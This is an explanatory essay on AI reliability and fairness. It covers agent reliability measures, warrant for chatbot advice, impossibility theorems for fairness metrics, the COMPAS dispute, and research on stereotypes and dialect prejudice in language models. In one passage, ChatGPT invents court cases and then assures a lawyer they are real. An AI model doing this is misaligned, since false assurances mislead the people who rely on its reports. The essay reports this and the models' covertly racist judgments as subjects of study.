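Durán borrows from the philosopher William Alston the idea that a reliable instrument usually gives good results over "an appropriate range of cases". It is often unclear which range is appropriate for an individual. Suppose a flagged claimant is self-employed and has just moved house. Of all flagged claims, 25% are improper, but the rate is 10% for self-employed people and 40% for recent movers. If the office's threshold for investigating is 33%, it should investigate her as a recent mover but not as a self-employed person. Looking only at people who are both might help, but the result would mean very little if the records contained only four of them.

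Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which is sensible but does not settle which to use when two equally narrow classes give different probabilities. A model's features determine the class. If nobody recorded house moves, the model treats people who have moved like those who have not, and its probabilities can be well calibrated overall but wrong for both groups. So "this claim has a 25% chance of being improper" means that about 25% of claims with similar recorded features are improper. The claimant can reasonably object that the developers left out the fact that matters in their case.

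Engineers cannot solve the problem, but they can write down the range of cases they have in mind. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a claim that a system is reliable is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The evidence may no longer apply when any of those conditions change, including the model, its instructions or its tools. If the benefits office rewords its language model's instruction, it can no longer cite the precision it measured before the change.

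### The reliability of AI agents

Changing conditions matter even more for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as searching the web, editing files or issuing refunds. In a paper whose first version appeared in February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from another benchmark, τ-bench. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, come from the team's website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

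| Dimension | What it means | How the team tested it | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeating a task gives the same result | Ran every task five times | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | Small changes do not spoil the result | Reworded instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail | 0.84–0.99 |
| Predictability | Stated confidence shows when the agent will fail | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | 0.43–0.84 |
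| Safety | Failures are rare and do limited harm | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | 0.77–1.00 |

The team measures how consistent an agent's results are on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because people can easily plan around an agent that always fails at a task. The original formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, and the team corrected it after four readers pointed out the error.

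Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate in customer service and very small on the research tasks, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

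Those two ranges exaggerate the lag somewhat. Failing consistently raises an agent's reliability score, so even a poor agent starts with a high score and has less room to improve. It is fairer to compare how far agents fall short of perfect scores. The most accurate agent fails about a quarter as often as the least accurate, while the shortfall in reliability drops from 0.31 to 0.13, or by a little more than half. Reliability still lags on that measure, but by much less. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that a straight line through the results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They do not expect this, because they think that going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

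The results on predictability matter most to someone deciding when to rely on an agent. The most accurate agent completed 80% of its tasks, but when a completed task was compared with a failed one, the agent had reported more confidence in the completed one only 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. Its user can expect one task in five to fail, and the agent's reported confidence is almost no help in predicting which.

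Reliability is worth measuring separately even for highly capable agents, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may always fail at the same few tasks, which its owner can give to somebody else, while the other fails at different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent. But they estimate that agents working alone where mistakes are serious would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. All the models they tested now have successors, and two benchmarks with one software set-up each are a narrow basis for predicting how the newer models will behave. The argument about the pattern of failures does not depend on the particular models.

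### Advice with no right answer to check

Every method described so far requires someone to eventually find out whether the system was right, which is often impossible. For example, if the claimant asks a chatbot whether to take an advance or borrow from her sister, she will never see how the option she rejects would have turned out, and people who knew all the facts might still disagree about which was better.

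In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose testing how far a model's recommendation holds up when the question changes. They first ask the same question repeatedly, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, then reword it or reverse the order of the options. If the recommendation changes, it has no warrant, meaning no adequate support. Next they narrow the question, for example to engineering students. A recommendation that changes here has conditional warrant, so the user needs to work out which kind of student she is buying for. Finally they ask about broader or neighbouring groups, such as high-school students. A recommendation that changes only at this stage has basic warrant, and one that never changes has strong warrant.

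They tried this on seven models with 100 everyday questions. The number of recommendations with no warrant ranged from 25 for the most capable model to 81 for a small one. A model's reported confidence was a poor guide to whether it would keep its recommendation. Asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, two models reported 100% confidence and then changed their answers when the question was repeated or reworded. Another was only 45% confident in its answer about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet it never changed its recommendation.

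For six of the seven models, recommendations with stronger warrant tended to be on questions where people agreed more. That is some evidence that the tests detect more than a model's quirks, but people can agree and be wrong. On 40 further questions that experts had already sorted into the four categories, the models' results matched the experts' category only 30% to 60% of the time. Vardi and Sedoc also point out that a "stubborn" model could give the same bad advice however the question was phrased, and earn strong warrant every time. Their tests are therefore better at exposing unsupported advice than at confirming good advice. The tests also don't give a probability that the advice is right, so the user cannot put the result into the cost formula. She can still require stronger warrant when a decision is hard to reverse.

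Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, published in August, look at what the user can do with an answer. They set three conditions for justified reliance, in addition to accuracy:

- Humility means that the system indicates the limits of its competence, and keeps doing so when the user presses it. ChatGPT failed this test when it invented court cases for two American lawyers and then, when one of them asked, assured him that the cases were real.
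- Access means that the user can inspect and challenge the basis of an answer. Some legal research tools cite real cases that do not support the point in question, so a lawyer has to read the case to discover the mistake.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice means that the system does not discount what people know or need because of who they are. In one test, a model gave a psychiatrist detailed guidance on reducing a drug dose safely and told a patient with the same problem to see a professional.

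Karnatak and colleagues argue that a surplus of one condition cannot make up for a lack of another. Links to sources do little for a user who doesn't open them because the system sounds confident, and a frank warning about uncertainty is of limited use to someone who cannot check the answer. This is convincing as far as it goes, but they do not say how much of each condition is enough, leaving that to judgement in each setting. The conditions also presuppose accuracy, which nobody can establish when there is no right answer to compare with. Meeting all three would help the claimant judge the advice, but it would not show that the advice was good.

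The system can give the claimant something to check by stating what would have changed its recommendation. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes this for every important choice that people delegate to an AI agent. The chatbot might recommend the advance and add that it would have recommended the loan if her sister could wait until spring for the money. The claimant, or an adviser helping her, can then change that one fact and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same, it did not depend on the stated reason.

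## What it means for a decision system to be biased

The cost formula and the calibration figures treat all claimants as one population, but a screen can be worth using on average and still make most of its mistakes about one kind of claimant. Those claimants may well call the screen biased and the office may deny it, and both can be right about the facts because "biased" has several meanings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines algorithmic bias broadly enough to cover unjust results, inaccurate results and results that merely differ between groups.

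### Five meanings of "bias"

Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define bias neutrally as a systematic deviation from some norm or standard. On this definition, a charge of bias is incomplete until someone names the standard.

In statistics, the standard is the true value. An estimate is biased if its errors tend to go in one direction. The invented system that was overconfident about its 100 riskiest claims was biased upwards for those. Errors that cancel out are not bias in this sense, however large they are.

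Cognitive bias is a systematic error in human judgement. For example, an official who knows that the screen flagged a claim may notice only the evidence against the claimant. According to the encyclopedia, people can go wrong by applying tests designed for human bias to software, which does not reach its outputs the way people reach judgements.

Bias can also mean a difference between groups, either in outcomes, when a system flags one group more often than another, or in error rates, when it makes mistakes about one group more often. Both differences can be counted, but the counts don't show whether anyone has been wronged.

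Calling a system unfairly discriminatory is a moral judgment. Stinson uses Friedman and Nissenbaum's (1996) definition, under which a computer system discriminates unfairly if it denies people a good or an opportunity, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Whether a difference in outcomes meets that definition depends on the grounds for it. In 1971, the US Supreme Court ruled against the Duke Power Company, which required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement made far fewer Black employees eligible and had little to do with job performance. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that the same difference would have been legal if the job had really required a diploma.

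A statistically accurate system can still be unfair. Suppose racism at a university holds some students back, and a model accurately predicts that they will get lower grades. Refusing them places because of this prediction could be unfair, but the university could help them by using it to offer extra teaching.

### Alphabetical order

Stinson uses alphabetical order as an example of a rule that is unfair in one use and harmless in another. In the 2020/21 school year, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes by surname. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet were the last to get a teacher. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started school two weeks late.

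On another occasion, Stinson supervised an exam for the last alphabetical section of a large mathematics course. Of about 80 students whose surnames began with Z, all but one were Asian. The alphabetical rule had again sorted people by ethnicity, but nobody was disadvantaged, because their hall had the same lighting, desks and paper as the others.

The rule was the same both times, and the lists of names were accurate. In US census data from 2000, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. Alphabetical order is therefore a rough proxy for ethnicity wherever it is used, but it does harm only when the people at the end get less. The school boards could have drawn lots for the order of the classes. Some children would still have waited two weeks, but their surnames would not have determined which ones.

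### One screen, two groups

Alphabetical order is easy to judge because a surname is no reason to delay a child's schooling. A claims screen is harder to judge because it flags people for reasons that bear on whether their claims are proper. Suppose the 10,000 claims in the hypothetical office come from two groups of equal size.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Improper claims | 200 | 50 |
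| Flagged claims | 640 | 160 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 40 |
| Base rate | 4% | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 25% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2.4% |

The screen catches the same share of improper claims in both groups, and a flag is equally likely to be correct in both. But it flags 480 of the 4,800 proper claims in group A and only 120 of the 4,950 in group B, so an honest claimant in group A is about four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B.

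This follows from the base rates. Let *p* be a group's base rate. The screen's correct flags are then *p* × sensitivity, as a share of all the group's claims. At a precision of 25%, three wrong flags accompany each correct one, and in general the number is (1 − precision)/precision. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags, and dividing by the share of proper claims, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

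FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × sensitivity.

For group A this is (0.04/0.96) × 3 × 0.8, or 10%. For group B only the first factor differs, so it is (0.01/0.99) × 3 × 0.8, or about 2.4%.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to prove that if two groups have different base rates, a system with the same precision for both cannot also have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate for both. The one useful exception is a system that never flags anyone wrongly.

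The office can still choose which measure to leave unequal, and Chouldechova describes three options. It can accept the unequal false positive rates. It can keep precision equal and cut group A's false positive rate to 2.4%, but sensitivity in group A would then have to fall to about 19%, and the screen would catch 39 improper claims there instead of 160. Or it can let precision differ, which Chouldechova thinks may be the best option in some cases. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 6% in both groups, a flag would be correct 36% of the time in group A and 12% of the time in group B. An official who acts only on flags with at least a 33% chance of being correct would then have a reason to act on those in group A and ignore those in group B.

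Treating two groups equally by one measure is not always an improvement. The office could equalize the false positive rates by raising group B's to 10%, but this would mean investigating another 375 honest people and would help nobody in group A. Flagging equal shares of both groups would not be a sensible target for this screen either, because a perfect screen would flag 4% of claims in group A and 1% in group B.

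### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova was responding to a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The tool uses a questionnaire that covers topics such as earlier arrests, work and housing, but not race. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Their counts cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

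| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*. Its main evidence was that a higher-risk score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. A separate group, Flores and colleagues, found that the scores were also calibrated by race.

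ProPublica replied that these measures suit the company's customers, who are mainly judges, and that a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal sees things very differently. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how often people with that score reoffend, which is precision. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about his chance of getting a high score anyway, which is the false positive rate.

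Both sides had measured something real, and with base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, the tool could not have passed both tests. This only partly excuses it, because the formula requires a gap somewhere but does not determine its size. COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than white ones, 72% against 52%. If it had flagged 72% of white reoffenders with the same precision, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 32% instead of 23%, still below the 45% for Black defendants. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for only part of the gap. Chouldechova also found that a gap remained after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

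According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica also made a data processing error that inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the precision figures substantially but has little effect on the false positive rates, on which ProPublica based its charge of bias.

### The result for risk scores

Northpointe might have hoped to escape the conflict by reporting only the scores and leaving the thresholds to judges. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this would not work. They set three conditions:

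- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the property being predicted get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have it also get the same average score in each group.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. If scores are calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate, *p*. Let *x* be the average score of improper claims and *y* the average score of proper ones. Then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, so *y* = (1 − *x*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). This makes *y* equal to (1 − *x*)/24 in group A and (1 − *x*)/99 in group B. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, both equations can hold only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so every improper claim scores 100% and every proper one scores 0%.

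The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so the conflict would remain if officials estimated the risks instead of software. The conditions can be approximately met only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. Each of the early proofs dealt with a fixed combination of measures, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the analysis to every finite checklist of measures.

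How far a score falls short of the three conditions also matters. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that for any score that is calibrated overall, the violations, suitably weighted, add up to the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of the positive cases and its share of the negative ones. Suppose the claims screen gives every flagged claim a 25% risk and every other claim a 0.5% risk. Its mean squared error is about 0.02. Group A makes up 80% of improper claims and 49% of proper ones, so the weighted violations total about 0.02 × 0.31, or 0.006. Nearly three quarters of this total comes from the higher average scores of honest claimants in group A. The rest comes from the unflagged claims, of which 0.9% are improper in group A and 0.2% in group B.

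An adjustment that leaves the error unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another, while halving the error halves the total across measures. Better prediction is therefore one of the few remedies that do not require choosing between the measures. However, violations in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small total does not guarantee that each violation is small.

### Mismeasured base rates

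These results assume that the recorded base rates are accurate, and critics object that they may not be. COMPAS was judged against new arrests, but many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often, the groups' true rates of offending may differ less than their recorded rates.

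Correcting the base rates does not necessarily make a system fairer, though. Suppose group B really has 200 improper claims, like group A, but the office never discovered 150 of them because the screen did not flag them. The base rates are now equal, so a screen could in principle meet every condition. But this one catches only 40 of group B's 200 improper claims, a sensitivity of 20% against 80% in group A, which the faulty records had hidden. The false positive rates are still 10% and 2.5%. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting outcomes that are harder to misrecord, such as arrests for violent crime instead of minor offences, but they concede there is no easy solution.

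A decision system can also change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to comply partly based on how the system will classify them. In the invented office, claiming properly lowers a person's chance of a flag from 80% to 10% in group A and from 80% to 2.4% in group B, so people in group A have slightly less to gain from doing so. The impossibility results still hold for whatever base rates emerge, but an office should not assume that those rates would be the same without its screen.

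### Whether some measures matter more

The impossibility results would pose no moral problem if fairness required only one of the conflicting measures. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration within groups is the only one of eleven proposed measures that could be required. He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the chance on the label as each person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

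In room A, twelve people have coins labelled with a 75% chance of heads and eight have coins labelled 12.5%. In room B, ten people have coins labelled 60% and ten have coins labelled 40%. An algorithm predicts heads for every coin labelled above 50%. If the coins land in the proportions their labels predict, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and precision is 75% in room A and 60% in room B. Nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B only because the chances of heads there are closer to 50%.

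The example shows that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, but they may still do harm in a benefits office. Hedden acknowledges that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that race, unlike a room, affects people's circumstances and has been a basis of oppression. In a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, critics argue that his reasoning does not apply to most decision systems now in use, and that some of the measures he rejects might be necessary for them.

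Calibration is also too easy to satisfy. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to minority applicants, so it scores everyone by neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants in the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy people who live in poorer areas.

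Which error matters most depends on its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* observes that extra false positives for Black defendants seem unfair if a high score leads to jail, but not if it leads to helpful services. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, traces the dilemma to judging each decision in isolation. A benefits office could, for instance, keep paying flagged claimants while it checks their files. The false positive rates would still be 10% and 2.4%, but wrongly flagged claimants would no longer lose their rent money.

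### Thresholds and costs

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to start from costs, and recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same threshold to everyone, even though error rates will then usually differ. To equalise the false positive rates, the office would need a higher threshold for group A than for group B. It would then investigate some claims from group B while paying claims from group A that were more likely to be improper. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves that thresholds remain the best kind of rule even for an organisation that requires equal false positive rates, so the dispute is about where to set them.

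A single threshold is fair only if mistakes cost everyone about the same. The office's threshold of 33% was based on £150 of harm to a wrongly investigated claimant. If people in group A have no savings and a delay costs them £350, their threshold should rise to 50%. The philosopher Robert Long argues for different thresholds in such cases because fairness requires giving equal weight to the harm that errors do to each group. Setting thresholds by race or sex may be illegal, but the office could ask each claimant what a delay would cost instead of using their group. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves accept that one threshold is not always best, for example when a lender wants to improve the distribution of wealth over the long run.

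### Testing whether a system is unbiased

Even after choosing a measure, a tester has to choose which groups to compare. COMPAS scores were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so the same rating overstated women's risk relative to men's. For this reason, some places, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women and men. Using separate tools breaks another common fairness rule, that a system should not consider sex at all.

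Checking sex and age separately can miss a problem too. Suppose a screen wrongly flags 10% of honest young women and 10% of honest older men, but no honest young men or older women. If the four groups are the same size, the false positive rate is 5% for women, men, the young and the old, so comparing the rates by sex or by age would show no disparity.

"Unbiased" can therefore refer to several properties, and no single test could confirm them all. A vendor could mean that the scores are calibrated by race, that error rates are equal for men and women, or only that the software never receives data on race or sex. A benefits office could instead have experienced staff check a random sample of claims, then test whether the false positive rate for disabled claimants is within two percentage points of the rate for everyone else. The office would still have to explain to claimants why it chose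 that measure, those groups and that margin.

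## The argument that bias comes from human data and culture

When an AI system treats one group worse than another, people often say it learned to do so from humans. In June 2020, an image circulated on Twitter in which a face-sharpening tool had turned a blurred but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied, "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." He said that the tool made everyone look white because its training pictures mainly showed white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson, who disagrees with him, describes this view as popular among AI researchers.

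Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Machine learning systems learn regularities in records that people made.
2. Those records carry prejudice and past inequality.
3. Learning preserves both.
4. Nothing else adds bias.
5. So the fault lies with people, and the cure is better data.

The argument explains how a system can discriminate even if none of its developers wanted it to. Premise 1 mostly just describes training, and premise 3 seems to follow from it, because a model that didn't use a pattern in its training records would predict those records less accurately. Premise 4 is much weaker, since developers' choices can also add bias, but the other three premises can be tested without it.

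### Word associations

The best-known early test appears in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), published in *Science* in 2017. It builds on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. People are usually quicker when flowers and pleasant words share a response key than when insects and pleasant words do. Caliskan and colleagues looked for the same associations in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. Their embedding had 300 numbers per word and was built from 840 billion words of web text.

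Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with 300 dimensions. The similarity of two words is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To find out whether a word *w* is associated more with women or with men, Caliskan and colleagues took its average similarity to a set *A* of words such as "she" and "daughter", and subtracted its average similarity to a set *B* of words such as "he" and "son":

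s(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean cos(*w*, *a*) − mean cos(*w*, *b*).

If "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.40 to the female words and 0.25 to the male ones, its score would be the difference, 0.15. The test then compares whole sets of words and regroups them at random to estimate how often chance alone would produce as large a difference.

The embedding reproduced the psychologists' results. Male names such as Kevin were closer to words like "salary", and female names such as Donna to words like "wedding". European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. A simple program that rated film reviews by adding up such associations would score a review lower if someone changed a character's name from a typically white one to a typically Black one.

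The size of these effects is less certain than their existence. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that the test systematically overestimates bias. But Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender associations of 50 occupations and the share of workers in those jobs who were women in the United States in 2015. A measure that was mostly noise would be very unlikely to match official employment figures so closely. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) estimated how removing particular documents from the training text would change an embedding's bias, which makes it possible to find the documents that contribute most.

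Other systems match the world much less closely. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compared pictures from three image generators with the people who run American hospitals. Men hold 73% of chief executive posts, but they made up 100% of the chief executives drawn by DALL-E, 96% of Midjourney's and 68% of Imagen's. Among chief nursing officers, 9% of whom are men, the figures were 46%, 7% and 38%. Premise 3 could still be true, because it concerns the records, not the world, and online pictures of executives may well overrepresent men. But the results show that learning from human records does not guarantee that a system's output matches reality.

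### When language models acquire stereotypes

Language models are trained in several stages and could pick up stereotypes at any of them. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines when they do by testing more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. It uses open models, whose developers publish the checkpoints and training text.

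Their main tests use pairs of sentences, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people and another describing it as full of diligent people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. In principle, a model with no preference scores 50%. In a run of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, the score on the CrowS-Pairs test rose from 46% before training to 58% after 20,000 steps. The steep rise ended within the first 7% of pretraining, and the overall score then stayed fairly stable.

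The model was learning to predict ordinary text over the same period. Yahia and colleagues suspected that it picked up stereotypes in the same way as any other common combination of words, so they counted how often the key words of each sentence occurred within 40 words of each other in a sample of the training text. They compared this count with what chance would produce, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

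PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [P(*u*, *v*) / (P(*u*) × P(*v*))].

If "Italy" and "lazy" occurred together twice as often as chance predicts, their PMI would be 1, and if "Italy" and "diligent" occurred together as often as chance predicts, their PMI would be 0. The text would then favour the stereotype by the difference, 1. The more the text favoured a stereotype, the more the model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence, even after adjustments for word frequency and sentence length. As premise 3 predicts, this correlation was absent before training and statistically significant from step 2,000 onwards, in both model families and on both tests.

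If the text produces the stereotypes, different text should produce different ones. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data and found broadly similar patterns of bias in all of them. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Mixing two large collections of text, Dolma and DCLM, had no consistent effect either. On the second test, StereoSet, the model trained only on Dolma scored 61.0% and the one trained only on DCLM 61.9%, but a model trained on 75% DCLM scored 63.5%.

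Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Every training run has a random seed, a number that determines things like the model's starting weights. In ten runs of a smaller model that differed only in the seed, overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.9 percentage points, and scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. Only 72 pairs concern physical appearance, so the 19.4-point difference amounts to 14 pairs. On StereoSet, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.84 points, so five models trained on identical data would typically span about 2 points, compared with 2.5 for the five mixtures of Dolma and DCLM.

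So the experiment gives little support to the idea that developers can remove stereotypes by choosing different websites. It is weaker evidence against premise 3, because all 25 mixtures relied heavily on web text. If a stereotype is common across the web, replacing one part of the web with another will not remove it.

The stereotypes also survived post-training. Yahia and colleagues disrupted a model's internal representation of the word "Italy", which weakened its preference for the stereotype, and then restored the original values at one point in the network to see how much of the preference returned. In the post-trained model, values taken from before post-training restored the preference about as well as the model's own values did. Post-training did change the strength of some preferences, such as stereotypes about professions, which became 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9% weaker in Llama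 3.2.

The tests have faults. Before any training, OLMo 2 1B assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in only 21% of the pairs about religion. Its weights were still random, so something about the sentences, such as the length or spelling of the words, must affect the score. After 20,000 steps the figure was 41%, which taken literally would mean that the model was still biased against religious stereotypes. Changes during training are therefore more informative than the distance from 50%. The largest model had 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and the main tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, whereas a benefits office would use its answers. Yahia and colleagues also tried a question-answering test, but many early checkpoints simply favoured a particular answer letter.

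### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, had already asked whether a model's biases come from pretraining or from the examples developers use to tune it afterwards. They studied 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a decision. To test for anchoring, they might ask a model what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answer shifted in the direction people's answers usually do.

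The researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each one separately on the two datasets that developers had used to tune them, repeating each combination three times with different seeds. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models tuned on the same dataset, which suggests that the tuning data was not the main source of the biases. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping fits, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, by tuning data 0.028 and at random 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

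This shows that pretraining matters more than the tuning data, but 0.104 is a poor fit, so much of the variation has some other explanation. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the human text, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, and either could make their biases differ. Itzhak and colleagues also used a tuning method that needs less compute and cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. They may therefore have underestimated the effect of tuning, although the Llama 2 and Mistral models had been tuned in full.

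One result fits poorly with the claim that models copy human bias. People tend to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion. On one test of this tendency, both models scored close to zero before their original tuning. Afterwards, T5 scored 0.50, but OLMo scored −0.32, the reverse of the human pattern. Pretraining seems to have influenced which biases the tuning brought out, but this is a weaker claim than saying the models had absorbed human biases and kept them.

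### Prejudice against a dialect

People express prejudice in ways that tests of stereotyped sentences do not capture, including by judging others for how they speak. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models, including GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English. Many of the standard English tweets were translations of the others. For example, one tweet read "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers asked the models about the people who wrote the tweets, without stating anyone's race.

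The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid" and with less prestigious jobs. When Hofmann and colleagues asked for verdicts in imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants convicted of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. The trials were artificial, but only the text differed between conditions. Experiments with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that the models were not simply reacting to nonstandard writing in general.

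When asked directly about African Americans, the same models were much more positive. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had additionally trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives the models linked to African Americans rose from 0.2 in GPT-3 to 1.0 in GPT-3.5. For the adjectives they linked to the dialect, it barely changed, from −1.1 to −1.0. The proposed explanation is that web text contains both open racism and mockery of the dialect, and that developers filter out the open racism and train against it but overlook the mockery. Common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

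That account fits premises 2 and 3 well, but the stereotypes about the dialect were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in surveys of Americans since 1933. Perhaps people write worse things online than they admit to researchers. If they don't, training made the prejudice stronger, so "preserves" is the wrong word.

Newer models show a similar prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. Tweets in standard English got better ratings, usually by a small or moderate margin when the models rated tweets one at a time. The gap generally widened when they rated the standard and dialect versions of a tweet together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for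 hiring, where a system is likely to compare applicants. Telling the models each tweet's dialect often made the side-by-side ratings more biased, although Hofmann and colleagues had found that models were more positive when race was explicit.

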